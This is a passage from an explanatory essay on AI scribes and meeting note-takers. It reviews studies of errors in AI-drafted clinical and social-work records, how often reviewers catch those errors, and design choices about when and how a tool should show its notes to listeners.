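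None of the social workers thought they had let AI mistakes into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI mistakes in their colleagues' records. We'd expect this if people often miss mistakes, because they don't know about the ones they miss. The interviews can't show how often people miss mistakes, and few local authorities can find out. Bruff said their evaluations tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records.

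Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, acknowledges in *Scribe and prejudice?* that it's unclear how much checking the drafts need. Parker worries about mistakes that a careful reader could still miss, such as a slight but persistent gender bias in the summaries. A social worker who reads one record at a time would have trouble seeing a pattern that only appears across hundreds. But Parker also thinks that AI records, used responsibly, may turn out as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. AI records should be compared with those notes, but the study didn't do this.

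The person who signs the record has a lot to lose if it is wrong. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions. Families care about checking too. At the same webinar, Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a social care assessment and judged the process much less favourably when the description didn't mention anyone checking the AI's summary.

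Having to re-enter AI-drafted notes in another system may give people a reason to read each line, though designers usually try to remove this kind of duplicated work. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a small South Korean study by Joung, Nam and colleagues, four social workers who visit older people at home used an AI scribe called Care Fish for two weeks. They found and corrected its mistakes when they entered the notes again in their existing record system. The study included only four workers and didn't test a version without re-entry, so it's hard to know how much the extra step helped.

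### What doctors find in their drafts

Doctors have counted the mistakes more systematically. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors answered a short survey about the mistakes in 356 of the drafts.

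| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts | Share with a serious risk of harm if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented something | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something people said | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that could have caused serious harm. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another incorrectly listed a patient as having diabetes. In a less serious error, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

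These figures include only the problems that doctors noticed. Doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and one who had forgotten that the patient mentioned weight loss wouldn't have listed it as missing. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare drafts with transcripts.

It's also hard to agree on what counts as a mistake. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes, using two AI models to challenge each suspected error. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a confirmed failure, depending on the standard applied. The audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the figure from Davis.

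Some mistakes in AI-drafted notes are easy to spot. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe drafts from their heart clinic in Amsterdam in which the stomach medicine pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a report that the patient was having no fun. Other mistakes are harder to spot. After another patient talked about past cancer treatment, the draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which looks normal in a medical note even though a cardiologist wouldn't give that advice.

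Meijer and de Jong used to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found it unsafe to do the same with AI drafts. They now think doctors should read every line, although waiting for the draft and checking it makes the gap between patients somewhat longer.

On average, checking doesn't seem to use up all the time a scribe saves. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. With the scribe, they spent about 1.6 minutes less on notes per appointment, even though their notes got about 15% longer. But one clinician said that checking and correcting took at least as much time as writing notes had before. The average time would also fall if many clinicians barely checked their notes, and the study didn't measure how many mistakes remained.

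### Why counting edits doesn't settle it

Hospitals can easily count how much of a draft a doctor changes before signing it. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed 9% of the words in a typical note and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also identifies a group of heavy editors, about 13.5% of the total, who probably restructured their drafts completely.

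General practitioners in the UK vary similarly in how often they correct AI notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 users of AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their AI notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. In the same survey, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, but the figures don't show whether doctors who found more errors also corrected more notes.

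The three ear, nose and throat doctors at Davis found almost nothing wrong with their drafts, but changed about 34% of the words in a typical note, based on a sample of 21 notes. The sample is small, but it suggests that a lot of editing has little to do with accuracy. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* gives other reasons, such as matching the conventions of a specialty and providing enough evidence for billing. Conversely, a doctor may read a draft carefully, find it correct and change nothing.

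Some edits do suggest close reading. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with the final notes and found that when clinicians reworded a draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A doctor who changes "has pneumonia" to "may have pneumonia" has probably thought about whether the draft is true.

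But even edits that seem important to the person making them may not improve the care that follows. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes on consultations they hadn't conducted and saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. An independent panel then compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. Doctors checking notes on their own visits might do better, because they can draw on their memory of the conversation.

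### How many mistakes people catch

The obvious way to test whether doctors check AI notes would be to plant mistakes in the drafts, have doctors review them after real or simulated consultations, and count how many mistakes remain. No such experiment seems to exist for notes of a conversation. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, makes the broader criticism that published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians catch errors or even review the notes.

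*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes a very small, unplanned test of whether doctors check AI drafts. Six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes with the help of these drafts. One of the 50 drafts that the researchers audited described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five doctors removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in.

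One mistake is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the same audit shows that doctors also leave things out. The AI had omitted something in six drafts. When the six doctors wrote notes on those cases without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers suggest that these details weren't very important.

There is better evidence for speech recognition, an older technology. According to *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. So people can catch many mistakes when they check. But speech recognition mostly gets individual words wrong, which often produces nonsense like the plant care. A language model can write a false sentence that fits the rest of the note, so reviewers may well catch fewer of its mistakes.

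The best evidence on why people accept such output comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular AI users. These users checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the AI had been right many times before. Some chose not to check, while others realised only afterwards that they hadn't really checked, for instance when a cited article turned out not to exist.

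The researchers then had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted mistake but still passed the basic tests that people could run. Although people had been told that these tests didn't cover everything, they fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the mistake in, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

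People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is consistent with people needing more time to check, but some of the extra time may have been spent fixing the mistake, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have helped those who missed it. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers fixing 57%.

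An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If people check notes the same way, a social worker who finds invented suicidal thoughts in one record might read the next one very closely, find it accurate, and go back to skimming.

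The 39% isn't an estimate for notes. A social worker took part in the conversation, so she may notice a false claim about suicide more easily than a programmer notices a bug that appears only in unusual cases. But the programmers could reopen the full list of requirements and compare it with the code, while a social worker without a recording or transcript can only compare the draft with her memory.

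### Checking from memory

An early study of AI meeting summaries suggests that people are willing to correct a record even when they don't remember the meeting well. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025, first released in 2023) had seven people at Microsoft try a prototype on recordings of their own meetings from one to two weeks earlier. Six were comfortable adding to or editing the summaries even if they were unsure of the details or didn't clearly remember them. One said, "For editing, I won't wait until I'm super confident."

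Participants may have made changes they wouldn't have bothered with at work, because the researchers had asked them to fix the summaries. Nobody tested whether the changes were correct, but the study raises the possibility that reviewers add mistakes as well as remove them. Colleagues would have little reason to doubt a wrong line that someone at the meeting had apparently corrected.

People who know they'll get a record may also remember less of the conversation to check it against. In the word-list experiments, though, the loss was much smaller when people only had to recognise words they were shown. Checking a draft note is a bit like taking the recognition test. If the note says that the patient takes methadone, the doctor can see that it's wrong, but if it leaves out the patient's weight loss, nothing on the page reminds her of it. Topaz, a researcher quoted by The Hospitalist, says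 omissions are harder to spot than inventions because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

The Pennsylvania clinicians described relying on the draft instead of their memory, but also using their memory to check it. One was relieved to "not rely on my memory". Another found the patient histories so inaccurate that they had to correct them almost immediately, "while it is still fresh in memory". It's hard to do both with the same note, because a doctor who learns what happened in the visit from the draft can't use that knowledge to check it.

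Drafts usually arrive within a minute, so how soon a clinician checks one depends mostly on her schedule. If she checks between patients, she remembers the visit better but may have less time than in the evening, when she has seen perhaps 20 other people since. Even an early check won't catch everything. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues, 2026), one intensive care doctor described sometimes remembering a missing detail only after signing a note written without an AI scribe.

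### Links back to what people said

A reviewer wouldn't have to rely on memory if each line of the note were linked to the words it came from. Several people in the Microsoft study asked for links to the full transcript or the video. The prototype could already show a few lines of the conversation around each summary, which sometimes helped. One person was puzzled by an item, opened the surrounding conversation, and remembered that a software bug had stopped the team from seeing the slides. The AI seemed to have mixed this up with something else.

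Research on documents also suggests that people find source passages useful. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), people checked AI answers about police reports, legal papers and other documents. When they had no source passage, or a poor one, they often searched for keywords instead. Long passages were hard to use, and one participant said that highlighting the sentences that supported each part of the answer helped a lot.

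But people don't necessarily make more corrections when they have better sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI answer about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, yet edited its text in much the same way. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made it difficult. Doctors checking AI notes between patients would probably have the same trouble.

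If the speech recognition misheard a drug's name, a link from the note to the transcript would lead to the same wrong name, so the reviewer would need the audio. But the Amsterdam clinic's system deletes recordings a week after it produces the note. Links also can't reveal omissions, because omitted information has no line in the note to click on. Marking the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use might help, but in a long consultation this would also mark a lot of talk that nobody wants in the record, and none of these studies tried it.

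People may also trust the link too much. The Care Fish workers began comparing their own observations with the recording and the AI's citations, which took on a kind of authority. For example, an older man might say he is managing fine when the social worker can see that he can barely stand. The link would correctly show what he said, and she might feel less sure about writing down what she saw.

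Software could do some of the checking, but it would need careful tuning. *One note in three* reports that an AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one set of instructions and 79.0% under another, with the same evidence. A checker that confirms too few errors could miss real mistakes, while one that confirms too many could raise so many false alarms that the doctor would soon learn to ignore them.

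Another option is to have a second person check the notes. Morgan, who runs social work in the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff there must edit every AI note and that their managers also check the notes. The managers look for records that are personal to the family and don't read as though AI wrote them. But they weren't in the conversation, so they can't easily tell whether a well-written record is true. Removing the signs of AI writing could also make readers less likely to suspect any remaining mistakes.

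Parker argues that employers should reserve some of the time the tools save for social workers to check notes. This would address the time pressure that kept people from using the evidence in *PaperTrail*, and it requires no new technology. But many councils adopted the tools because they were short of staff, so they will be tempted to fill that time with more cases.

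## When should the AI show what it has written?

If the engineer's note-taker shows each line immediately, she can correct "Tuesday" while her colleague is still in the room, but she has to read during the discussion. Showing nothing until the end lets her listen, but she then has to check the notes from memory, which people often do poorly. Between these extremes, the tool can show new lines at a natural pause, with or without a maximum wait, or when she asks.

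| Timing | When text appears | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | As soon as the AI has written it | The chance to fix a mistake or recover a missed point at once | Reading throughout the conversation |
| At breakpoints | At a natural pause, such as the end of an agenda item | The listener's train of thought | Software may misjudge the pause, or none may come |
| After a bounded delay | At a pause, or at a set time limit if no pause comes first | Some of the listener's attention and most of the text's usefulness | An interruption whenever the limit runs out |
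| On demand | When the person asks | Control over one's own attention | The person has to know when to ask |
| Only at the end | After everyone has finished | The whole conversation | Nobody can correct the notes on the spot |

Nobody seems to have compared all five timings for notes of a real conversation. Much of the evidence comes from research on computer alerts, such as email notifications, where designers face a similar choice. It suggests that most people would do best with a tool that holds its summaries until a real break but lets them ask for one sooner. However, some people need to see the words live, and a tool that made everyone wait would exclude them.

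### Counting the seconds of reading

One way to compare timings is to add up how long people spend reading. This example uses assumed reading times. A student watches a nine-minute (540-second) lecture while a tool posts either a summary every 15 seconds or structured notes every 90 seconds, roughly the intervals in the lecture experiment by Chen and colleagues.

| Illustration | Rolling summaries | Structured notes |
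|---|---|---|
| Pieces of text | 540 ÷ 15 = 36 | 540 ÷ 90 = 6 |
| Assumed reading time for each | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total time not spent on the speaker | 72 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Share of the lecture | 13% | 11% |

By this count, the student loses 12 more seconds with summaries than with structured notes, so she should learn slightly less. But students in the experiment learned more with summaries. The prediction is even less accurate if she also needs one second to find her place after each piece of text, because she then loses 108 seconds with summaries and 66 with structured notes.

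The prediction would also reverse if each block of structured notes took 15 seconds to read, for a total of 90 seconds. Reading time matters, but even exact figures wouldn't be enough to choose a design, because they leave out how much the text helps the student. If each piece covers everything since the last one, the average remark is 7.5 seconds old when its summary appears and 45 seconds old when it appears in structured notes. A glance at the summary is therefore more likely to help the student follow what the lecturer is saying now.

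### A panel that stays and a question that interrupts

Continuous text can also cause trouble when people don't read it carefully. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of showing AI text with 15 employees of a global technology company. Participants supplied recordings of their own meetings. Each then watched two or three excerpts of about five minutes with the AI running and described how they would react if the meeting were live.

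One design was a panel beside the video that listed the topics as they came up and the goals the AI had inferred, with coloured bands linking the two. Nobody had to respond to it. The other design showed nothing until the AI judged that the group had no clear goal after five minutes, or had drifted from its goal. A question then appeared asking whether to stop and reflect, and people had to choose an answer to dismiss it. The panel was a lot like structured notes that grow on screen, though neither design produced notes in the usual sense.

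Five of the 15 people felt overloaded by the panel. One said, "Skimming already maxes out the cognitive load," and didn't expect to click on a topic for details during a meeting. Six said they tended to overlook or ignore the panel. Six initially accepted the AI's version of their goals and noticed discrepancies only when the researchers questioned them further.

By contrast, five people felt pressed to answer the question or needed time to refocus afterwards, and four found it intrusive. But six quickly objected when its content or timing was wrong. Making AI text less prominent to spare people's attention may therefore also make its mistakes harder to notice.

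Both designs could be late. The panel sometimes showed a topic the group had already left, and the question could be about a goal people had just settled. Still, live text had benefits that a final recap couldn't provide. One person realised from the panel that the group was spending a long time on a technical point that wasn't very important, which they could have pointed out in a live meeting.

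The numbers are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. People watching a recording don't have to think of a reply, and they already know roughly what happens next. An interviewer was also asking them about the AI, so they probably paid it more attention than they would at work. Nobody tested what they missed while reading.

### Waiting for a natural pause

Research on breakpoints began with the observation that people generally agree on where one action ends and the next begins in everyday activities. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes experiments in which people watched videos of chores such as washing dishes and marked these points. Their marks often matched to within a second.

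Breakpoints come in different sizes. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be switching from writing code to running it, a medium one moving to another file in the same project, and a coarse one leaving the work to put on some music. In a meeting, the rough equivalents would be the end of a remark, the end of discussion on a question, and the end of an agenda item.

Oasis is software that holds an alert until the user reaches a breakpoint of the requested size. If an email arrives while someone is writing, the alert can wait until she finishes the paragraph. The case for doing this is fairly strong. Iqbal and Bailey cite an experiment in which interruptions made people take up to 27% longer over a task and make up to twice as many errors. In their own earlier experiments, people who received alerts at breakpoints were less frustrated and returned to work sooner than people interrupted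 immediately. Alerts at larger breakpoints were even less disruptive. This is likely because mental effort drops briefly when people finish one thing, before starting another.

In those experiments, the researchers picked the moments by hand. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) tested whether software could find them. The software detected breakpoints reasonably well but was worse than expected at telling their sizes apart. Delivering alerts at breakpoints still reduced frustration and reaction time, and the best size of breakpoint depended on what the alert was about.

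Choosing when to show text is harder in a conversation than during solo work, because the listener doesn't control the pace. Someone writing a document can stop to read an email and find the document unchanged, but when a colleague finishes a remark, somebody else starts talking. A listener may also be busiest at the end of a remark, since it could be her turn to speak. Interviewers who used the proactive version of ProbeAssist had this problem when a suggested question appeared at the end of each answer. Fine breakpoints such as these therefore seem a poor time to show text to anyone who has to reply.

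The end of an agenda item is probably a better time to show notes, but the software has to recognise it. In seven of the 12 meetings that people supplied for *Are We On Track?*, topics emerged that changed the direction of the discussion. Some teams also drift from one subject to the next without pausing. If the tool waits for a clear break in such a meeting, it may show nothing until the meeting ends.

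### What an AI gains by holding back

Waiting can improve the content of what the AI says as well as its timing. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech agent that reads a document before a video call about it, then joins the call and speaks up when people get a fact wrong or can't remember one. Bad timing is more disruptive with speech than with text, because nobody else can comfortably talk at the same time. By default, the agent acts only if a problem persists into a second turn of the conversation, and then waits for a silence before speaking.

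The delay gives people a chance to correct themselves. In tests on simulated discussions, a speaker misstated a fact and corrected it two turns later. Jarvis stayed silent after the correction about 97% of the time. When the delay and the check for corrections were switched off, in 80% of cases it spoke before the speaker made the correction.

A note-taker could benefit in the same way. If someone says "Tuesday" and a colleague replies that the lab is closed until Thursday, a tool that writes immediately will show the wrong day and have to change it, while one that waits for a few remarks can write "Thursday" the first time. The engineer has less to correct and sees less text changing on her screen.

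How long an agent should wait is much less clear. Oh and colleagues also ran 14 live sessions in which 23 people discussed research papers with Jarvis. In the last two parts of each session, people tried an "enthusiastic" setting that could act on a problem after one turn, then a "deferent" one that had to wait for three turns. Jarvis decided to step in 40 times with the first setting and 20 times with the second, but people's ratings didn't clearly favour either. Everyone tried the settings in the same order, after three earlier parts with the agent, so practice and tiredness could have hidden or created a difference.

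Even a short delay could make an AI's answer come too late. In one session, people wondered how a device streamed sound and video, but by the time the voice assistant Jarvis explained, they had moved on to a survey. A late written note is easier to ignore than a spoken answer, but reading it still draws people's attention back to the earlier subject.

### Putting a limit on the wait

If the AI waits for a pause before showing text, a time limit ensures that the text still appears when no pause comes. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied this method, called bounded deferral, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005). If a person is busy when an alert arrives, the system holds it until she is free or the time limit runs out, whichever comes first.

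For office work, the limit on waiting can be short. Horvitz and colleagues examined three working days of data from 113 people who had set their own rules for what counted as busy, using signs such as computer activity and nearby conversation. The data contained 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within a minute or two.

The researchers treat these durations as an upper bound on the wait, since an alert can arrive partway through a busy period. This holds for any single period but not for the average, because more alerts arrive in long periods than in short ones. If alerts arrive at random, the average wait is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, divided by twice the mean. Their figures give (43.1² + 51.8²) ÷ (2 × 43.1), or about 53 seconds. This is longer than the average busy period, but still short enough for most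 emails.

They also calculated, from records of past activity, how a four-minute limit would have affected one week of email for two employees. The number of alerts arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to four for one person and from 80 to none for the other. Neither person had worked with the delays, so the study doesn't show whether they would have concentrated better or worried about what they were missing.

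The method depends on people becoming free soon, but a person in a meeting may be busy for an hour. If the engineer has no free moment, each piece of text will appear when its time limit runs out, perhaps while somebody is in the middle of a sentence. A two-minute limit would then delay every note by two minutes, and the notes would still distract her. A student in a dense lecture would have the same problem.

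The AI could limit how long it holds back each piece of text according to how quickly that text loses its value. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz treat the length of the delay as something to optimise. The email tool that Horvitz and colleagues extended let people choose different delays for messages of low, medium and high urgency. In a note-taker, a line that gives the engineer a task might appear within a minute, because she can only object while the others are there, and a topic heading could wait until the end of the meeting. But the AI would have to judge what is urgent, and it can't alert her to a commitment that it has failed to write down.

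### Letting the person ask

The clearest comparison of ways to time interruptions used a video game. In McFarlane (2002), *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, 36 people moved stretcher-bearers around a screen to catch characters jumping from a building. Small matching puzzles interrupted them, covering the game while it kept running. Like listeners, the players couldn't pause what they were supposed to follow.

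Each player tried four arrangements, in which puzzles appeared immediately, at quieter moments in the game, every 25 seconds, or when the player chose to open them after a brief flash. Players saved the most characters when they chose the moment themselves, and the fewest with the fixed schedule. When puzzles appeared immediately, players finished them soonest but made more mistakes on them. However, when players could put the puzzles off, they finished more of them late or not at all.

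With the fixed schedule, about seven puzzles piled up before each interruption, and players had to clear them all before they could see the game again. This is a bit like a tool that posts a long block of notes every minute or two, except that a listener can ignore the notes. A fixed schedule would therefore probably harm listening less than the experiment suggests. Still, the experiment is decent evidence for giving people control when they can't pause their main task.

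But people can only ask for text if they suspect they need it. The engineer won't ask to see a line about Tuesday if she doesn't know it's wrong. Having to remember to check is also tiring. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) ran a two-week field study of office workers who turned off their email notifications. Iqbal and Bailey summarise the study as showing that people would rather be interrupted by alerts than repeatedly check for new messages themselves.

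As a compromise, the AI can signal that something is ready and let the person decide when to see it. In some parts of the live sessions, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and spoke only after someone invited it to. On a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive, people rated the raised hand 4.70 and direct speech 3.57. They had always tried direct speech first, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the agent. Ten people preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended.

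Jarvis typically waited 6.5 seconds for permission to speak, but one wait in ten lasted more than 50 seconds because people let the current speaker finish. Nine contributions expired because nobody responded within a minute. In other cases, someone had already supplied the right fact by the time Jarvis spoke.

Jarvis also displayed its pending answer on screen, and people sometimes read it and said it themselves. That may be good for the group, but it means the signal that Jarvis had an answer also showed people the answer. A note-taker would leave the listener more freedom by showing a plain dot instead of a preview, because she may read a preview before deciding whether she wants to.

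### Waiting until the end, or nearly

Most ambient scribes already wait until the end of the visit to show their notes, so the notes don't distract doctors during the conversation. But doctors also can't correct mistakes until then, when the people who could clear up a doubt may have left.

A tool could avoid some of this by showing the notes shortly before the end. Six of the 15 people in *Are We On Track?* wanted help towards the end of a meeting, as long as there was still time to act on it. One suggested getting it about two-thirds of the way through. A note-taker might show nothing until five minutes before the end, and then only the decisions, names and dates. The engineer would see "Tuesday" while her colleague could still correct it. A doctor could go over the main points of the draft before the patient leaves.

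This seems sensible for many meetings, but it needs testing. It takes time that people may not have, and it misses whatever they decide in the last few minutes. A group in a hurry might also approve the list without reading it properly.

### Who needs the words live

Many deaf and hard-of-hearing people rely on live text to take part in a conversation. Someone who can't hear a question has to read it in time to answer, so a good summary ten minutes later can't replace live captions. Designers therefore shouldn't treat captions as a distraction to delay.

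Captions still compete with people's faces for attention. *Since U Been Gone* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which automatic captions improved access but could weaken social connection if people looked at them for too long. Placing captions where reading them takes less attention away from the speaker is better than withholding them.

Lee and colleagues tested a system called EngageSync that shows text on request in virtual-reality meetings. A person looks at another participant's avatar and pinches two fingers together. If that participant is speaking, a live transcript appears beside the avatar. Otherwise, a summary of their last remark appears. In tests with groups of three and seven avatars, people spent more time looking at others than they did with a transcript panel fixed to the table, and felt more socially present. So the position of the text, as well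 as its timing, affects attention. Showing captions beside a colleague in an ordinary meeting room would require special glasses, but a video-call program could easily put them below the speaker's face.

People attending a meeting in their second language may also benefit from seeing a word they couldn't make out. But Szarkowska and colleagues found that fast subtitles can be hard work for them. A transcript that stays on screen in blocks might suit them better than captions that vanish after a few seconds. Little direct evidence exists on how AI notes affect these listeners, so choosing one format for all of them would be rash.

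Someone returning from an interruption needs a short summary of what they missed. Suppose the engineer leaves for five minutes to take a call. At 150 words a minute, she misses about 750 words. If she reads the transcript of everything she missed at 250 words a minute, she needs three minutes and misses another 450 words while she reads. She could read a short summary much faster and miss much less of the conversation.

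EngageSync shows such summaries beside the relevant avatars when a person comes back, and returns to its normal mode after the person has read them. People caught up faster and remembered more with it than with captions that followed the avatars but showed nothing said earlier. The advantage was larger in the group of seven, where there was more to catch up on. In an early version of the set-up, speech recognition got about 15% of words wrong, and 89% of the summaries were accurate. Someone who missed the conversation would find it hard to spot the inaccurate ones.

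Live text also lets people correct mistakes that a recording can't settle. If the AI records a promise the engineer didn't intend to make, the audio may only repeat her ambiguous words, but in the meeting she could explain what she meant. This is a good reason to show somebody the notes early, but not to show everyone. Several people in *Are We On Track?* wanted the AI's questions to go first to the organiser, who could decide whether to interrupt the group. A note-taker could similarly send doubtful names and dates to one person, although that person would listen less well.

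### Settings for each person

A tool can show the same material at different times and in different forms on each participant's screen. A deaf participant could have a continuous transcript and ask for summaries when needed. The engineer could keep her screen empty until the end of each agenda item, except for tasks assigned to her, which would appear within a minute. A colleague who arrives late could request a summary of the first ten minutes and then close it.

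Captions and summaries need separate controls. Otherwise, someone who needs live captions would also have to see headings and task lists, and a manager who turned off live notes to help people concentrate would also turn off a colleague's captions. Each person should also be able to choose privately, so that nobody has to explain a hearing loss to get captions. A single screen on the meeting-room wall can't offer private, individual choices because everyone sees the same thing.

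McFarlane's results support giving people a choice of arrangement. Of the 36 players, 17 most liked choosing the moment themselves, but five ranked that last, and each of the other arrangements was the favourite of at least five players. Players also tended to perform better at the game with the arrangement they preferred.

This may not carry over to learning. Players could see a character hit the ground, but a listener often doesn't know what she has missed. The lecture and school experiments suggest that students often don't notice which kind of help teaches them most. People can judge fairly well whether they can follow the words and whether a panel annoys them, but they are less reliable at judging how much they will remember.

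The default setting therefore matters, especially since many people will never change it. A reasonable default would keep live captions one click away and hold summaries until a clear break in the conversation, with a button for anyone who wants them sooner. It should probably also vary with the type of meeting. Participants in *Are We On Track?* thought a decision-making meeting might need more frequent prompts than a routine update. The engineer may want to see every date mentioned in a contract negotiation but nothing while her team is trying out ideas.

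## Which parts of note-taking should stay with the person?

A tool that holds its summaries until the end of an agenda item still selects and phrases all the content itself. The engineer has less to read during the discussion, but just as much reason to stop listening. Designers can also divide the work so that the tool handles the tedious parts and she does some of the work that requires following the conversation.

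Researchers have tried several ways of dividing note-taking between the person and the AI, and people generally like the results. But the studies mostly measured effort and satisfaction, not what people remembered. The best evidence that the division matters for learning is still the lecture experiment, in which students did better with short summaries than with finished structured notes.

### Marking a moment

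In the simplest design, the person presses a button when something important comes up, and the AI writes the note later. Suppose the engineer's AI note-taker records her planning meeting with everyone's agreement but shows her only a button.

At 10:12 a colleague promises her the test results by Thursday, and she presses the button. The tool stores the time and displays nothing. At 10:31 somebody proposes moving her deadline, so she presses again and objects. At 10:44 the group chooses a supplier. She presses a third time and types "cost?" because she doubts the price.

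As the discussion ends at 10:50, the tool writes a note for each mark. People usually mark something a moment after they hear it, so the tool uses the minute before each mark and the half-minute after. It mistakenly writes "Tuesday" in the first note, but her colleague is still there, and they correct it together. The third note describes the choice of supplier and keeps her "cost?" exactly as she typed it, which reminds her to bring up the price before everyone leaves.

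At 150 words a minute, the group has spoken about 7,500 words. The three marked stretches contain about 675 of them, or 9%, so she has little to check.

The idea of having people mark important moments themselves is older than today's language models. In *Markup as you talk*, Kalnikaite and colleagues let people press a physical button to mark important statements during a meeting (cited in Tsai, Chiu and Wang's *GazeNoter*, 2024). Older devices also linked handwriting to an audio recording, so that a pen stroke or a turned page marked the place. At least one current product, Earmark, lets users "pin moments" while they talk (*During a meeting*), though this doesn't show that pinning helps.

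Earlier research found that highlighting an automatic transcript gave people more useful notes and better recall. But people have to read a live transcript to highlight it, and they can press a button without looking, so the button should distract them less. It may also do less for memory. Kelly and Risko's students forgot many of the words they wrote down, and pressing a button takes less thought than writing. If marking helps, it's probably because the engineer has to keep listening for things worth marking.

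She also can't mark what she misses. If she answers email from 10:20 to 10:30, her notes will have a gap. The tool could fill it with a full recap, but then she would have less reason to listen. Marking also works badly when a remark becomes important only later. For example, a passing comment about a supplier's staffing might explain a delay that comes up half an hour later. A searchable transcript would be a reasonable compromise, because she could find the comment but would have to look for it.

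Tsai and colleagues also object that a mark captures only what people said. It can't record the listener's own thought about it unless she adds a word or two.

### Expanding a few words into a note

The person can also write a few words and have the AI turn them into full sentences. *NoTeeline* (Huq, Samee and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that does this for online videos. A viewer types something like "pipe -> high to low pressure", and GPT-4 Turbo expands it using the transcript from that point in the video. The model is also given a few of the viewer's earlier notes so that it can imitate their style.

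Twelve people, mostly students, used NoTeeline for one video and an ordinary note editor for another. With NoTeeline, each note was 47% shorter and took 44% less time to write, but people wrote about 19 notes instead of 15, so total typing fell by only about a third. They also paused or rewound the video less with NoTeeline, 0.6 times on average instead of 4.9, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

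The drop in pausing is encouraging because people can't pause a meeting. But if people using the ordinary editor couldn't have paused the video, they might have written less or missed more of it, so the benefit in live conversation could be smaller or larger. Huq and colleagues also didn't test whether people understood or remembered the videos better.

Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the expanded notes, and the summaries based on them, to fully automatic ones. One said that focusing on keywords was "less mentally draining". Four found the expanded notes wordy or repetitive. An automated check rated 93.2% of the expanded text consistent with the transcript, so roughly one note in 15 may contain a mistake. People may also find it harder to doubt a sentence that builds on their own words and imitates their style.

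How much the person contributes depends on how much they write. One participant wrote only "met", and the tool produced a sentence about the Metropolitan Museum of Art's location and size. The participant supplied only the topic, and the rest of the content came from the AI. A note like "slow - reducing fat mass. fast - reducing muscle mass" contains the comparison, so the AI only has to tidy the wording.

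The design has most trouble with thoughts that aren't in the transcript. When one participant wrote down her own ideas, the model responded with a request for the relevant transcript. Such failures occurred in 4 of 559 requests, but that count covers only visible failures. The model could also replace a personal thought with something similar from the video without anyone noticing.

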